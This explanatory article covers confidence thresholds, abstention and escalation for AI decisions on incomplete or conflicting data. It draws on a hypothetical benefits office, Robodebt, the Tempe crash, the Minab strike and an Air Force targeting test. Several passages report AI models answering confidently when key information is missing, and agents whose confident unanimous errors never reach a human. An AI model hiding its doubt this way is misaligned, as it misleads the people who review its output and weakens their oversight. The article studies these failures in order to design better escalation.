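# Confidence thresholds and escalation for AI decisions made on incomplete or conflicting data

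## What a system can do with a doubtful case

A confidence threshold is the level of confidence at or above which an AI system acts without review. For each case, the system produces an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 1, which estimates the chance that the answer is right. Cases that score below the threshold are handled another way, most often by escalation, which means passing them to a member of staff. The Alan Turing Institute's short guide *Confidence Thresholding* lists fraud detection, automated loan decisions and autonomous vehicles among the method's uses.

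The arrangement works less well when the data behind a case are incomplete or conflicting. Data are incomplete when a fact that could affect the decision is missing or outdated. They conflict when sources support different decisions about the same case.

A hypothetical benefits office pays a housing allowance to households with an income below €1,500 a month. An AI system reads each claim and decides whether to grant it. Most files are in order, but some lack the latest payslip. In others, the payslip shows €1,420 and the tax record shows €1,610, so the two documents support opposite decisions.

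### Four responses and their costs

The system can act on the data it has. This takes no extra work at the time, but a wrong decision can later leave a family entitled to the allowance unable to pay its rent, or force the office to recover money that a family has already spent.

A system can collect more information by asking the claimant for the payslip or querying the employer. That takes days, and sometimes nothing comes back. *BELIEFRAG* (2026) describes a system that searches for documents before it answers a question. It searches again only if budget remains and another search has at least a 10 percent chance of making the question answerable.

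The system can abstain, meaning it gives no definite answer and may instead record that the claim cannot be determined. How much harm this does depends heavily on the setting. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), on AI agents that map disasters from satellite images, notes that declining a request loses minutes, while a confident wrong map can lead to deaths. The choice is harder for the benefits office, because a claimant whose file sits undetermined for six weeks still owes rent.

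The system can also escalate the case to a human reviewer, who may know things that the file does not contain and can telephone the claimant. But reviewers cost money, have queues, and make mistakes too.

A system abstains when it withholds an answer and escalates when it passes the case to someone else. The two often occur together, but a system can abstain without escalating, which leaves the claimant with no decision, or propose a decision and still send it for review. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a set of rules for software agents that work alongside staff, links the two. An agent declares an abstention with a reason, such as insufficient evidence or a conflict between policies, and a coordinating program then escalates the case to the right person. The protocol also lets an agent ask a colleague a short question, with fixed options and a default in case nobody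 replies in time. The default can be a problem. If it is "use last month's income" and nobody replies in time, the system acts on outdated data.

### Ten claims and a threshold

Suppose the office runs its system on ten old claims whose right outcome it already knows.

| Claim | State of the file | Confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | complete | 0.98 | right |
| B | complete | 0.96 | right |
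| C | complete | 0.93 | right |
| D | complete | 0.91 | right |
| E | complete | 0.85 | right |
| F | records disagree | 0.79 | wrong |
| G | complete | 0.74 | right |
| H | payslip missing | 0.66 | right |
| I | records disagree | 0.58 | wrong |
| J | payslip missing | 0.52 | wrong |

Coverage and selective risk describe the effect of a threshold. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides without a person, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Both terms come from research on classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) that can decline to classify a case, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives their standard definitions.

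| Threshold | Claims decided by the system | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10 | 100% | 3 of 10, or 30% |
| 0.70 | 7 | 70% | 1 of 7, or 14% |
| 0.90 | 4 | 40% | 0 of 4, or 0% |

Each higher threshold reduces errors but requires more review. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a threshold: set the highest tolerable error rate and find the greatest coverage, or set the coverage and find the lowest error rate. An office with enough reviewers for three claims in ten has to use the 0.70 threshold and accept its 14 percent error rate. The zero error rate in the last row is not reliable because it rests on only four claims, and a system that was wrong half the time would still get all four right about once in sixteen tries.

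The trade works only if the confidence score is reliable. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes that rejecting more cases usually but not necessarily lowers selective risk. Suppose claim J in the table, still wrong and still without its payslip, had a confidence of 0.97. At a threshold of 0.90, the system would decide five claims and get one wrong, a selective risk of 20 percent. Raising the threshold to 0.95 would send two more claims to review, but the system would still get one of the remaining three wrong, a selective risk of 33 percent.

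In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) proves the exact condition for avoiding this. For any two cut-offs, the cases that score between them must be right no more often, on average, than those that score above both. The altered table violates this condition because claims C and D, which score between 0.90 and 0.95, are both right, while only two of the three higher-scoring claims are.

### Doubt about the file and doubt about the answer

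Claim J could score 0.97 without a payslip if 97 of every 100 past claimants with J's job, address and family size earned less than the limit. A system that learned from those claims can grant J's with high confidence, and 0.97 may even be a fair estimate of the odds. But the file still contains nothing about what J earned last month. An ordinary confidence score addresses only whether the output is right, not whether the input contains enough information.

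More training does not remove the difficulty. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, list missing features among the reasons why a model cannot recover the right answer however many examples it has learned from. A larger archive of other people's claims will not supply J's payslip. (They treat separately the case unlike anything in the training data, where more examples could help.)

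A score can match results on average without reflecting whether the file is complete. Suppose the office runs every old claim twice, once with the payslip and once without, and the system is right on 95 percent of the complete versions and 55 percent of the stripped ones. If it gives 0.75 to all of them, then 75 percent of the answers scored 0.75 are right, and the score passes the usual test of calibration, the agreement between confidence and results. A threshold of 0.70 would still let every stripped file through. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) prove the general point by splitting a score's squared error into two parts. The first measures how far the score is from each problem's average success, and the second measures how far it fails to follow changes in the evidence within a problem. Calibration places no limit on the second part, which in the office's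 example is 0.2 squared, or 0.04, and makes up all of the error.

Real models show the same insensitivity in experiments. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that cutting the number of video frames from 18 to 6 changed a model's confidence by less than 6 percent. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) took 500 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct option in each with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option in 19 percent of cases, with a mean confidence of 0.69, and GPT-4o in 38 percent, with a mean of 0.86. Both models are now old, and a question missing its correct option is not quite the same as a file missing a payslip.

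The same study also tested the intact questions with added warnings that details might be missing, and confidence hardly changed. Tahermazandarani and her co-authors count this as a failure, which seems too harsh. The questions were complete and accuracy stayed about the same, so a confidence score based on the evidence should have stayed about the same too.

Confidence scores may reflect conflicting data less well than missing data. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, gave a small model invented patients with either Alzheimer-type decline or depression. On clear cases with moderate signs of Alzheimer-type decline, the model was always right, with a mean confidence of 0.85. When facts were left out, accuracy fell to 78 percent and confidence to 0.69. When the signs were contradictory, accuracy fell to 44 percent, but confidence fell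 only to 0.73. Each figure is based on nine trials, so these results are only suggestive.

A model may detect that information is missing and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that strong models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 percent of questions that lacked a necessary premise. After extra training on such questions, one model's written reasoning mentioned the missing premise in 78 percent of them, and the model abstained on 64 percent. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, 2024) had already found that the stronger models of that year did well when the documents they were given contained enough information, but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when the documents did not.

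Some systems require the model to answer even when the case is doubtful. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes three agents that settle bets on real events, and each agent must answer yes or no. A split vote goes to a person, while a unanimous vote takes effect. Agents gave confident wrong answers when the evidence looked substantial but lacked the critical piece. If all three make the same mistake, no person sees the question.

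### In the loop and on the loop

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name having a human "in the loop" and having a human "on the loop" as ways to secure oversight. A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches the system make decisions and can intervene. datacraft's *Human oversight*, which models its definitions on the EU's, also counts a person's part in designing the system as on-the-loop work.

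A threshold combines in-the-loop and on-the-loop review. At 0.70, the officers in the benefits office are in the loop for claims H, I and J and on the loop for the other seven. Officers on the loop can spot trends, such as a sudden rise in refusals, but will rarely catch a single bad claim. An officer in the loop can catch one, but only if they see what is wrong with it. *Trust Before Autonomy* argues that having a human in the loop is not enough, because people can check only what the system shows them, and without the evidence and the uncertainty their approval becomes a rubber stamp. For example, an officer who reads "grant, 0.97" with no mention of a missing payslip has no reason to object.

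### From rejected characters to escalated cases

The idea of rejecting doubtful cases began with machines that read text. The bibliography VisionBib's *25.4.2 General Character Recognition Issues* credits a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow with the first use of rejection in classification. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gave the best possible rule for rejecting, based on the penalties for an error and for a rejection. It also showed how the error rate and the reject rate depend on each other.

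By the 1990s, systems that read handwriting on tax and census forms could pass doubtful answers to a clerk. *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems* (Wilson, Geist and colleagues, 1996) describes systems that gave each result a confidence from 0 to 1, with a clerk typing in anything below the threshold. The paper counts the clerk's time as part of the system's cost, so the machine saved no money if machine and clerk together cost more than typing every form. On answers from the 1990 US census, the competing systems misread between 40 and 80 percent of the fields, but the best system's error rate fell to 6.3 percent when it could reject half of them.

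Later research developed learning to defer, in which the system takes into account how well the expert performs as well as how well the model does. It sends a doubtful case to a person when the person is likely to do better. Doku traces this approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020.

Today's agents, which search records and use software tools over many steps, face the same choice. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 of them on 750 audits of patient records. Each agent could answer yes, no, indeterminate for lack of data, or indeterminate because the medical picture was ambiguous, and it stated its confidence. A policy then accepted the audit or escalated it to a clinician. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8 percent of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5 percent. For each agent and its reviewers together to reach 76 percent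 reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's. A benefits office would want far better than 76 percent, but it would not find this difference in review work by comparing accuracy alone.

Before relying on any score, such an office checks whether each file has enough information to decide the claim and reconciles records that disagree. It then needs a confidence score that is higher when a decision is more likely to be right, a threshold based on what errors and reviews cost, and a test of that threshold on claims with known outcomes. Once it has these, it can work out which missing facts are worth waiting for, which claims its reviewers should see, and what information the reviewers need to catch mistakes.

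## How confident decisions on incomplete data have caused harm

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency had the same problem as the hypothetical benefits office, but on a national scale. It knew people's total earnings over a long period but not their earnings in each fortnight, and it demanded money back from them anyway. Something similar happened in a fatal car crash in Arizona, a missile strike on an Iranian school and a US Air Force experiment. Australia's scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI, and what part AI played in the missile strike, if any, is disputed.

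### Averaged income in Australia

In early 2015, Australia's benefits agency, Services Australia, began piloting a scheme known as Robodebt. The agency compared the income people on benefits had reported with their employers' figures, held by the tax office. People reported their income every fortnight, and their payment fell as that fortnight's income rose, but the employers' figures often covered a whole year. Where the two differed and the agency had no explanation, it calculated the debt by averaging the employer's figure across fortnights.

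According to passages of the official inquiry's report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia, the agency asked the recipient to go online and explain the difference. If the recipient did not reply, could not explain it or accepted the tax figure, the system divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights under review. It then compared each averaged amount with what the person could earn before losing benefit.

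A hypothetical student's full benefit is A$500 a fortnight. She can earn up to A$300 a fortnight without reducing her benefit, and loses 50 cents of it for each dollar she earns above that. She works for ten fortnights of the year and claims nothing, then studies for sixteen fortnights, earns nothing and claims the full benefit. Her employer reports paying her A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 a fortnight.

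| | Ten fortnights of work | Sixteen fortnights of study |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,300 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | none claimed | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | none claimed | A$400 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | 16 × A$100 = A$1,600 |

She owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of A$1,600. Her reports and the tax record do not conflict, because her reports cover only the fortnights she was on benefit and the tax record covers the whole year. Someone who earned A$1,300 in each of ten fortnights on full benefit, reported none of it and owes A$5,000 would have the same yearly total of A$13,000. Nobody can tell these two people apart from the yearly total alone, and A$1,600 is the wrong debt for both.

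Averaging gives the right answer when pay is steady. The expert whom the inquiry asked to examine the method wrote in Austaxpolicy that pay was unlikely to be steady for the many people who do not work standard full-time hours. The method worked particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

Several people could have noticed the wrong debts, but Robodebt made them harder to catch. Before the scheme, compliance officers investigated mismatches themselves and could ask an employer for payslips. Robodebt removed most of that work and left recipients to prove the figure wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. It treated people who never saw the agency's letter the same as people who agreed with it. A debt calculated from an average also looked just like one calculated from payslips, because both were exact dollar amounts.

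The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme published its report in July 2023. In the preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints, the commissioner calls averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". In 2020, the government had settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a library record of the Royal Commission.

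### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing outside a crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, notes in the summary of its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), that the road was dry and had street lighting.

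*Blind Spot*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes what the car's log recorded. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system labelled her a vehicle. Over the next few seconds the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her repeatedly, and the system switched her label between car, bicycle and "other". Each change reset the tracking, so the system did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path.

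The reset mattered because a single position isn't enough to calculate an object's speed. Suppose the sensors find an object 6 metres to the left of the car's path, then 4.6 metres a second later, and 3.2 metres a second after that. Any two of those readings give a speed of 1.4 metres per second, which puts the object in the path a little over two seconds after the last reading. If each new label erases the earlier readings, the system has only the 3.2-metre reading and can't use it to predict when the object will reach the path.

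The model labeled objects less accurately because it used closeness to a crosswalk as a sign that something was a pedestrian. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the NTSB report's finding that the design included no "consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Smart Cities Dive treats this as the reason the car did not stop. That explanation seems incomplete, since a tracker that kept the pedestrian's earlier positions could have predicted a collision without identifying her as a pedestrian.

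The sensors on Uber's self-driving car first registered the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 43 mph when it first detected her, according to Fox News. At that speed, a car covers about 108 metres in 5.6 seconds and about 23 metres in 1.2 seconds, and hard braking on a dry road takes roughly 25 metres. Uber had also designed the system to delay emergency braking for one second to limit false alarms, which used up most of the remaining time.

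The operator in the driver's seat was the last safeguard. Tempe police concluded that she had been watching a television show. The system's shifting labels were a clear sign of doubt, but it did not show them to her, and it alerted her only a fraction of a second before impact. Streetsblog SF (2019) reports that Uber had cut its test drivers from two per car to one five months before the crash, and that the team running the tests had no formal safety plan.

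### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. An unnamed official told NPR that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault (Michigan Public, 2026). The intended target was a Revolutionary Guard naval base next to the school.

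The school had once been part of the base. Satellite images from 2013 show one compound, and images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base and a separate entrance for the school. An outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Washington Post (2026). The record that US planners used still described the site as military.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an American analyst had spotted the change and flagged it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the entry. Senator Tim Kaine (2026) made the same complaint in a letter to the defense secretary, asking what formal procedures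 analysts have for reporting concerns about a target.

A second chance to correct the intelligence came just before the war. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports for CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of his sources said they did so out of "expediency", in a rush to supply targets. The alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Summarising CNN's reporting for the Chinese state agency Xinhua, 袁 (2026) adds in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* that analysts were short of time and first updated mobile targets such as aircraft, which they saw as the most direct threat. They left many lower-priority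 entries, including the one for Minab, unchanged.

Target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, is meant to catch such errors, but US doctrine makes it optional. The Decoder reports that it remains unclear whether anyone vetted the target in this case, and that a former senior intelligence official thought it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. The law is stricter, requiring an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

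Much of this chain rests on unnamed sources. On 2 July the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings. According to members of Congress cited by Cohen, an investigating officer had submitted a first version of a report in April, but Central Command, which ran the campaign, had held on to it. Kaine was still asking for the report's release on 24 July.

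Accounts of AI's part in the strike differ sharply. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials as saying that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, software that combines data from many sources, to identify top-priority targets in Iran. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's language model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Noema's opinion essay *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* describes a joint failure in which AI used data from before the school opened and nobody checked recent satellite images.

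Other accounts blame people alone. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the compound was probably on a target list that the US had compiled over decades. In this account, analysts overlooked changes in the images and public information about the school, or failed to enter it in the database. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) also thought human error was the likely cause.

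The evidence made public by July favours the account that human error put the school on the list, since the entry was already wrong in 2019. It does not settle whether Maven later recommended or ranked the site. Albergotti argues that AI would be unlikely to make this error because it can take in far more information than analysts can. That would be true of a system that searched current images and business listings, but one that read only the target database would have repeated the outdated entry, probably without flagging any uncertainty.

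### A targeting model that was usually wrong

The Air Force experiment hurt nobody, but it is the only one of the four cases with a published figure for the machine's confidence. Air & Space Forces Magazine (December 2021) reported that an experimental target-recognition program did well in perfect conditions, then failed after what Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described as a subtle change.

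flyingpenguin's *Subtle Tweak to AI Blows Up Missile Accuracy Test* describes a change in point of view. In the passage it quotes, the Air Force targeting program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. On the new data, the program was right about 25 percent of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time", Simpson said in the original report, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. He blamed the training data, which were wrong for the task.

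These are an officer's rounded figures from one test, and they don't show whether right answers scored higher than wrong ones. If every answer scored 0.90, no threshold could have separated the two. But scores that are far too high can still rank right answers above wrong ones. If, out of 100 answers, the 25 right ones scored 0.99 and the 75 wrong ones scored 0.87, the average would still be 0.90, and a threshold of 0.95 would have stopped every error. To find that threshold, though, the Air Force would have needed overhead images with known answers, and testing the program on those would already have revealed the problem.

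### Why hidden doubt does more damage

Two targeting programs can be equally inaccurate and cause very different amounts of harm. Suppose each identifies 100 objects and gets 25 right, but the first gives every answer a confidence score of 0.90 and the second gives every answer a score of 0.25. If the programs act only on scores of 0.90 or higher, the first acts on all 100 answers and makes 75 errors. The second acts on none, and an analyst reviews all 100.

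The confidence score matters even when an analyst reviews every answer. An analyst who sees 0.90 expects one answer in ten to be wrong and may check each one only briefly, while one who sees 0.25 expects three in four to be wrong and asks for another image. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, adds to the problem. But even a careful analyst with forty cases to review in an afternoon will start with the low scores. When a wrong answer is scored 0.90, the analyst therefore also loses the cue that would have prompted a check.

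A decision can lose that cue even without a score. Robodebt's exact dollar amounts did not show that they relied on a guess about when people had worked. In Minab, an old entry that read "naval base" was worded the same as a new one. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who did not compare current satellite photos with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the target. CNN's later reporting weakens that defence, because the databases did contain warnings about old information, and commanders who had the cue went ahead without the check.

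### Recurring faults and the reach of a threshold

Four faults recur in these cases, and a confidence threshold would have dealt with them unequally.

| Fault | Where it occurred | Could a threshold have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| An assumption fills a gap | Robodebt, Tempe, Air Force | Only if confidence fell when the fact was missing |
| Old data look like current data | Minab | No, unless the score took account of age |
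| The system discards conflicting evidence | Tempe | Yes, if the score covered the whole sequence of labels |
| Known doubt does not reach the decision | Minab | No, because the doubt sat in a separate tool |

Robodebt had no confidence score, but the agency could have created one. Suppose it had taken 200 debts calculated by income averaging, collected the payslips for each, and found that averaging gave the right amount in 60. It could then have given every averaged debt a confidence of 0.3, and any sensible threshold would have sent them all to an officer. Creating the score would have required payslips for only those 200 people. A simpler rule, that no debt goes out without payslips or other evidence of fortnightly pay, would also have worked.

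In Tempe, a confidence threshold applied to each label separately might have failed. A system can give "car" 0.9 at one moment and "bicycle" 0.9 half a second later, and both would pass a threshold of 0.8. A confidence score for the whole sequence of labels would have been low, because an object cannot be both a car and a bicycle. Escalation at that point would have been little use to the operator, who had less than six seconds to look up, understand and brake. The car needed a response it could make on its own, such as slowing down while the label kept changing. But a car that slows for every uncertain object will often slow unnecessarily, and Uber had added its one-second delay to limit false alarms of this kind.

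The Air Force program received images unlike those it was trained on, but its confidence did not fall enough to reveal the difference. A confidence threshold that works on familiar images does not protect against this failure. A separate check on the input could have caught the problem, even a simple one that detected the change of sensor and sent the first few hundred overhead images to analysts.

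A threshold on image recognition would not have helped in Minab. A program that examined the 2013 satellite picture could have reported a military compound with high confidence, and it would have been right about 2013. No score could have reflected the analyst's note either, because the note was in a tool with no link to the target database. The useful signal was the age of the record. The warnings in the databases were in effect a threshold on age, except that commanders could approve a strike without first updating the record.

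Blocking every outdated target would have delayed much of the first day's bombing, and commanders might reasonably have refused to wait in the case of missile launchers that could move within hours. The case for going ahead was weaker for buildings. Ships and troops might have left the base at Minab during a week's delay, but the buildings would have stayed, and comparing a recent satellite image with an old one would have shown the fence.

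## Check whether the available information is enough to decide

A missing fact matters only if it could change the decision. Robodebt went wrong because the same yearly income total could belong to either a student who owed nothing or a worker who owed A$5,000. By contrast, if the income limit for an allowance is €1,500 a month and a claimant's only income is a job whose contract caps her pay at €1,300, the benefits office can grant the allowance without her payslip.

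A case with missing facts can be decided when every possible value of those facts leads to the same decision. To test this, the office lists the values each missing fact could take, works out the decision for each combination, and checks whether the decision changes.

### Two patients and a stroke score

Doctors use the CHADS2 score to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Patients get one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 2 or more means high risk. *When to Stop Asking* (2026), a study of how language models judge incomplete medical cases, uses two patients as examples.

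| | Patient aged 80 with heart failure | Patient with high blood pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 1 | 0 |
| High blood pressure | unknown, 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 1 | unknown, 0 or 1 |
| Diabetes | unknown, 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Earlier stroke | unknown, 0 or 2 | unknown, 0 or 2 |
| Lowest possible total | 2 | 1 |
| Highest possible total | 6 | 4 |
| Result | high risk in every case | undeterminable |

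The lowest possible total, S_min, is the score if every unknown item gets its fewest points, and the highest, S_max, is the score if each gets its most. Whatever the missing facts are, the patient is at high risk if S_min reaches the threshold T, and not at high risk if S_max is below T. The case is determinable in either situation, and undeterminable when S_min < T ≤ S_max.

The 80-year-old's record is enough to decide even though it lacks three of the five facts, while the other patient's lacks only two and is not enough. A system that judged by the amount of information would get both cases wrong. *When to Stop Asking* tests for this mistake by showing a model one case that can be decided from the available information and one that can't, then adding a relevant fact to one of them that doesn't change whether it can be decided.

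Sometimes the file is complete but the decision rule has a gap. An office may know that a claim has a 70 percent chance of being valid but be unable to decide because nobody has settled how bad a wrong grant is compared with a wrong refusal. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) tests whether models can identify this kind of gap. It replaces the sentence about how bad an error would be with an irrelevant one of the same length. The model should then point out that this information is missing instead of deciding.

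### Certain predictions

Two totals are enough for CHADS2 because each item can only add points. A model that learned its rules from data may treat one fact differently depending on another, so nobody can tell in advance which combination is worst. The idea still applies, though. *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* treats a patient record with a missing test as the set of all complete records consistent with it. If a model gives the same answer for every record in the set, the missing test does not matter.

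*Nearest Neighbor Classifiers over Incomplete Information* (2020) calls such an answer a certain prediction, though in that paper the gaps are in the training data. Each way of filling the gaps produces one complete dataset, called a "possible world". *Naive Bayes Classifiers over Missing Data* (2023) gives an example using a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies how common a class is by how often each feature occurs in it and picks the class with the largest product. In one possible world, the leading class gets 4/9 × 3/4 × 3/4, or 0.25, and its rival gets 0.04. In the world least favourable to the leading class, the figures are 0.17 and 0.07. The leading class still has the larger product there, so the classifier picks it in every possible world.

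That example needed only one check because the worst world could be identified. Without that shortcut, ten missing yes-or-no facts require 1,024 checks, and thirty require more than a billion.

The test is also often too strict, because it treats very unlikely values the same as likely ones. A claimant whose last 24 payslips all fall between €1,180 and €1,220 could have earned €1,600 last month, so under the test her claim can't be decided without the new payslip. An office that escalated every such claim would send its reviewers many cases that nearly always turn out the same way.

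For these cases the office needs probabilities. Being 75 or over, or having had a stroke, would raise the total for the patient with high blood pressure to at least 2. If 40 percent of similar patients are 75 or over, 15 percent have had a stroke, and the two are independent, the chance of high risk is 1 − 0.60 × 0.85, or 49 percent, so either answer would be wrong about half the time. If the record showed an age of 60, the chance would fall to 15 percent, and a hospital could then decide whether to accept that risk.

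### Filling the gap with a plausible value

Many prediction programs cannot process a missing value, so their designers use imputation, filling the gap with a plausible value such as the average for similar cases. Robodebt's averaging was imputation because it filled in each unknown fortnight's income with an equal share of the total.

Imputation hides uncertainty because the filled file looks complete. Suppose 100 claims lack a payslip and similar claimants earn €1,400 on average, but 60 of the 100 claimants are below the income limit and 40 are above it. If €1,400 is entered in every file, the system grants all 100 claims, 40 of them wrongly. If the system is right on 97 percent of complete files that show €1,400, it may also give each filled file a confidence of 0.97, although the real chance of being right is 0.60. A confidence threshold then can't separate the filled files from the complete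 ones, because the system calculated its confidence after the missing income was filled in.

One remedy, called multiple imputation, is to fill the gap many times with different plausible values and count how often the decision changes. If 60 of 100 draws for a claimant fall below the limit, the system can report 0.60. Another remedy is to mark every value that someone filled in. Both depend on drawing the plausible values from the right people.

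### Why nobody ordered the test

Who the right people are depends on why the fact is missing. *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values* (Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues, 2023) uses three categories that the statistician Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. A blood test for infection can illustrate all three.

If the laboratory's machine breaks down for a day, the results are missing completely at random, and patients with results are a fair guide to those without. If the hospital tests nearly everyone over 65 and few younger people, whether a result is missing depends on age, which is in the record. Statisticians call this missing at random, a confusing name because the gaps follow a rule. Patients with results are still a fair guide to others of the same age.

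In the remaining category, the fact that data is missing is itself informative. A doctor may order no test because a patient looks well, and the record does not describe how she looked. Suppose doctors test 200 of 1,000 patients and 60 of the results are abnormal, while only 16 of the 800 untested patients would have had an abnormal result. Filling in the missing results from the tested patients would assign a 30 percent risk to people whose real risk is 2 percent. In a benefits office, the same method can underestimate income, since some claimants may leave out a payslip because it shows too much.

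A model given the missing-value markers can learn from them, for instance that untested patients usually do well. But that pattern depends on when doctors order tests. If the hospital starts ordering fewer tests to save money, a blank no longer means that the patient looked well. Nobody can tell from the records alone whether a blank is informative, because checking would require the missing values. The office could find out by choosing 50 claims without payslips at random and following up until it has every payslip.

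Informative gaps can also mislead a model during training. *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness* (2014) describes a test in which some values of one variable were deleted to make it look like a very good predictor in the remaining complete records. Ordinary naive Bayes ignores missing values, so it learned the false pattern. A more cautious classifier, which considers every way the gaps could be filled, gave no verdict.

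### Guarantees that hold only on average

Some methods come with a guarantee about their error rate, but missing data can undermine it unnoticed. Conformal prediction gives a range instead of a single figure, and uses held-out cases (cases with known answers that were not used to build the model) to make the range wide enough. A designer can set the ranges to contain the true value 90 percent of the time, but this guarantee applies to the average over all cases. If the ranges contain the true value for 93 percent of complete files and 63 percent of incomplete ones, and one file in ten is incomplete, the average is still 90 percent.

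Zaffran and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds on average for almost any method of imputation, whatever the reason for the gaps. They also show that it can fail badly for a particular set of missing facts. The range ought to widen when an important fact is missing. In their simplest simulation, which has three facts, their formula gives an ideal width of 3.3 for a complete record and 4.8 when the most important fact is missing. Ranges of width 3.3 would contain the true value in only about 74 percent of those incomplete records. In a larger simulation, the standard method's ranges hardly widened as more facts went missing, even though the model's input marked the gaps.

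Sometimes a method does worse for the group with complete data. Zaffran and her co-authors also predicted the platelet levels of 28,855 severely injured patients on arrival at hospital. The standard method exceeded 90 percent overall but fell below that level for patients with complete records.

They solve this by hiding in the held-out cases the same facts that are missing from the new one, and then setting the width. A benefits office can do the same by removing the payslip from old, complete files and measuring how often the system is still right. The proof covers only data missing completely at random, because people who choose not to send a payslip may differ from those whose payslip was removed for the test. *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction* (Fan, Park and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to all three categories of missing data by reweighting the held-out cases.

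The mathematics and the simulations are better evidence of the problem than a newer test on intensive-care records. *Beyond Imputation* (Fan, Vo and colleagues, 2026) predicted how long patients would stay. The ranges from a method based on imputation contained the true value 89 percent of the time overall, but fell below the 90 percent target for 27 of 50 patterns. That count is weaker evidence of how common the problem is than it appears, because the test had only about 47 patients per pattern. With so few, roughly half the patterns would fall below 90 percent by chance even if the method were perfect.

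### Language models that know the rule and skip the check

A language model can explain CHADS2 correctly and still fail to identify when missing data leave a patient's score undetermined. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 94 short cases based on 16 medical scores. Of these cases, 32 were complete, 30 were incomplete but determinable, and 32 were undeterminable. The models had to answer "met", "not met" or "unable to determine". Each model was tested only on scores it had already explained correctly, so not knowing the rules cannot explain its errors.

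When prompted to reason step by step, the models were right on 96 to 100 percent of complete cases, 79 to 100 percent of determinable ones and 36 to 73 percent of undeterminable ones. When prompted for just the answer, GPT-5.2 was right on 11 percent of the undeterminable cases.

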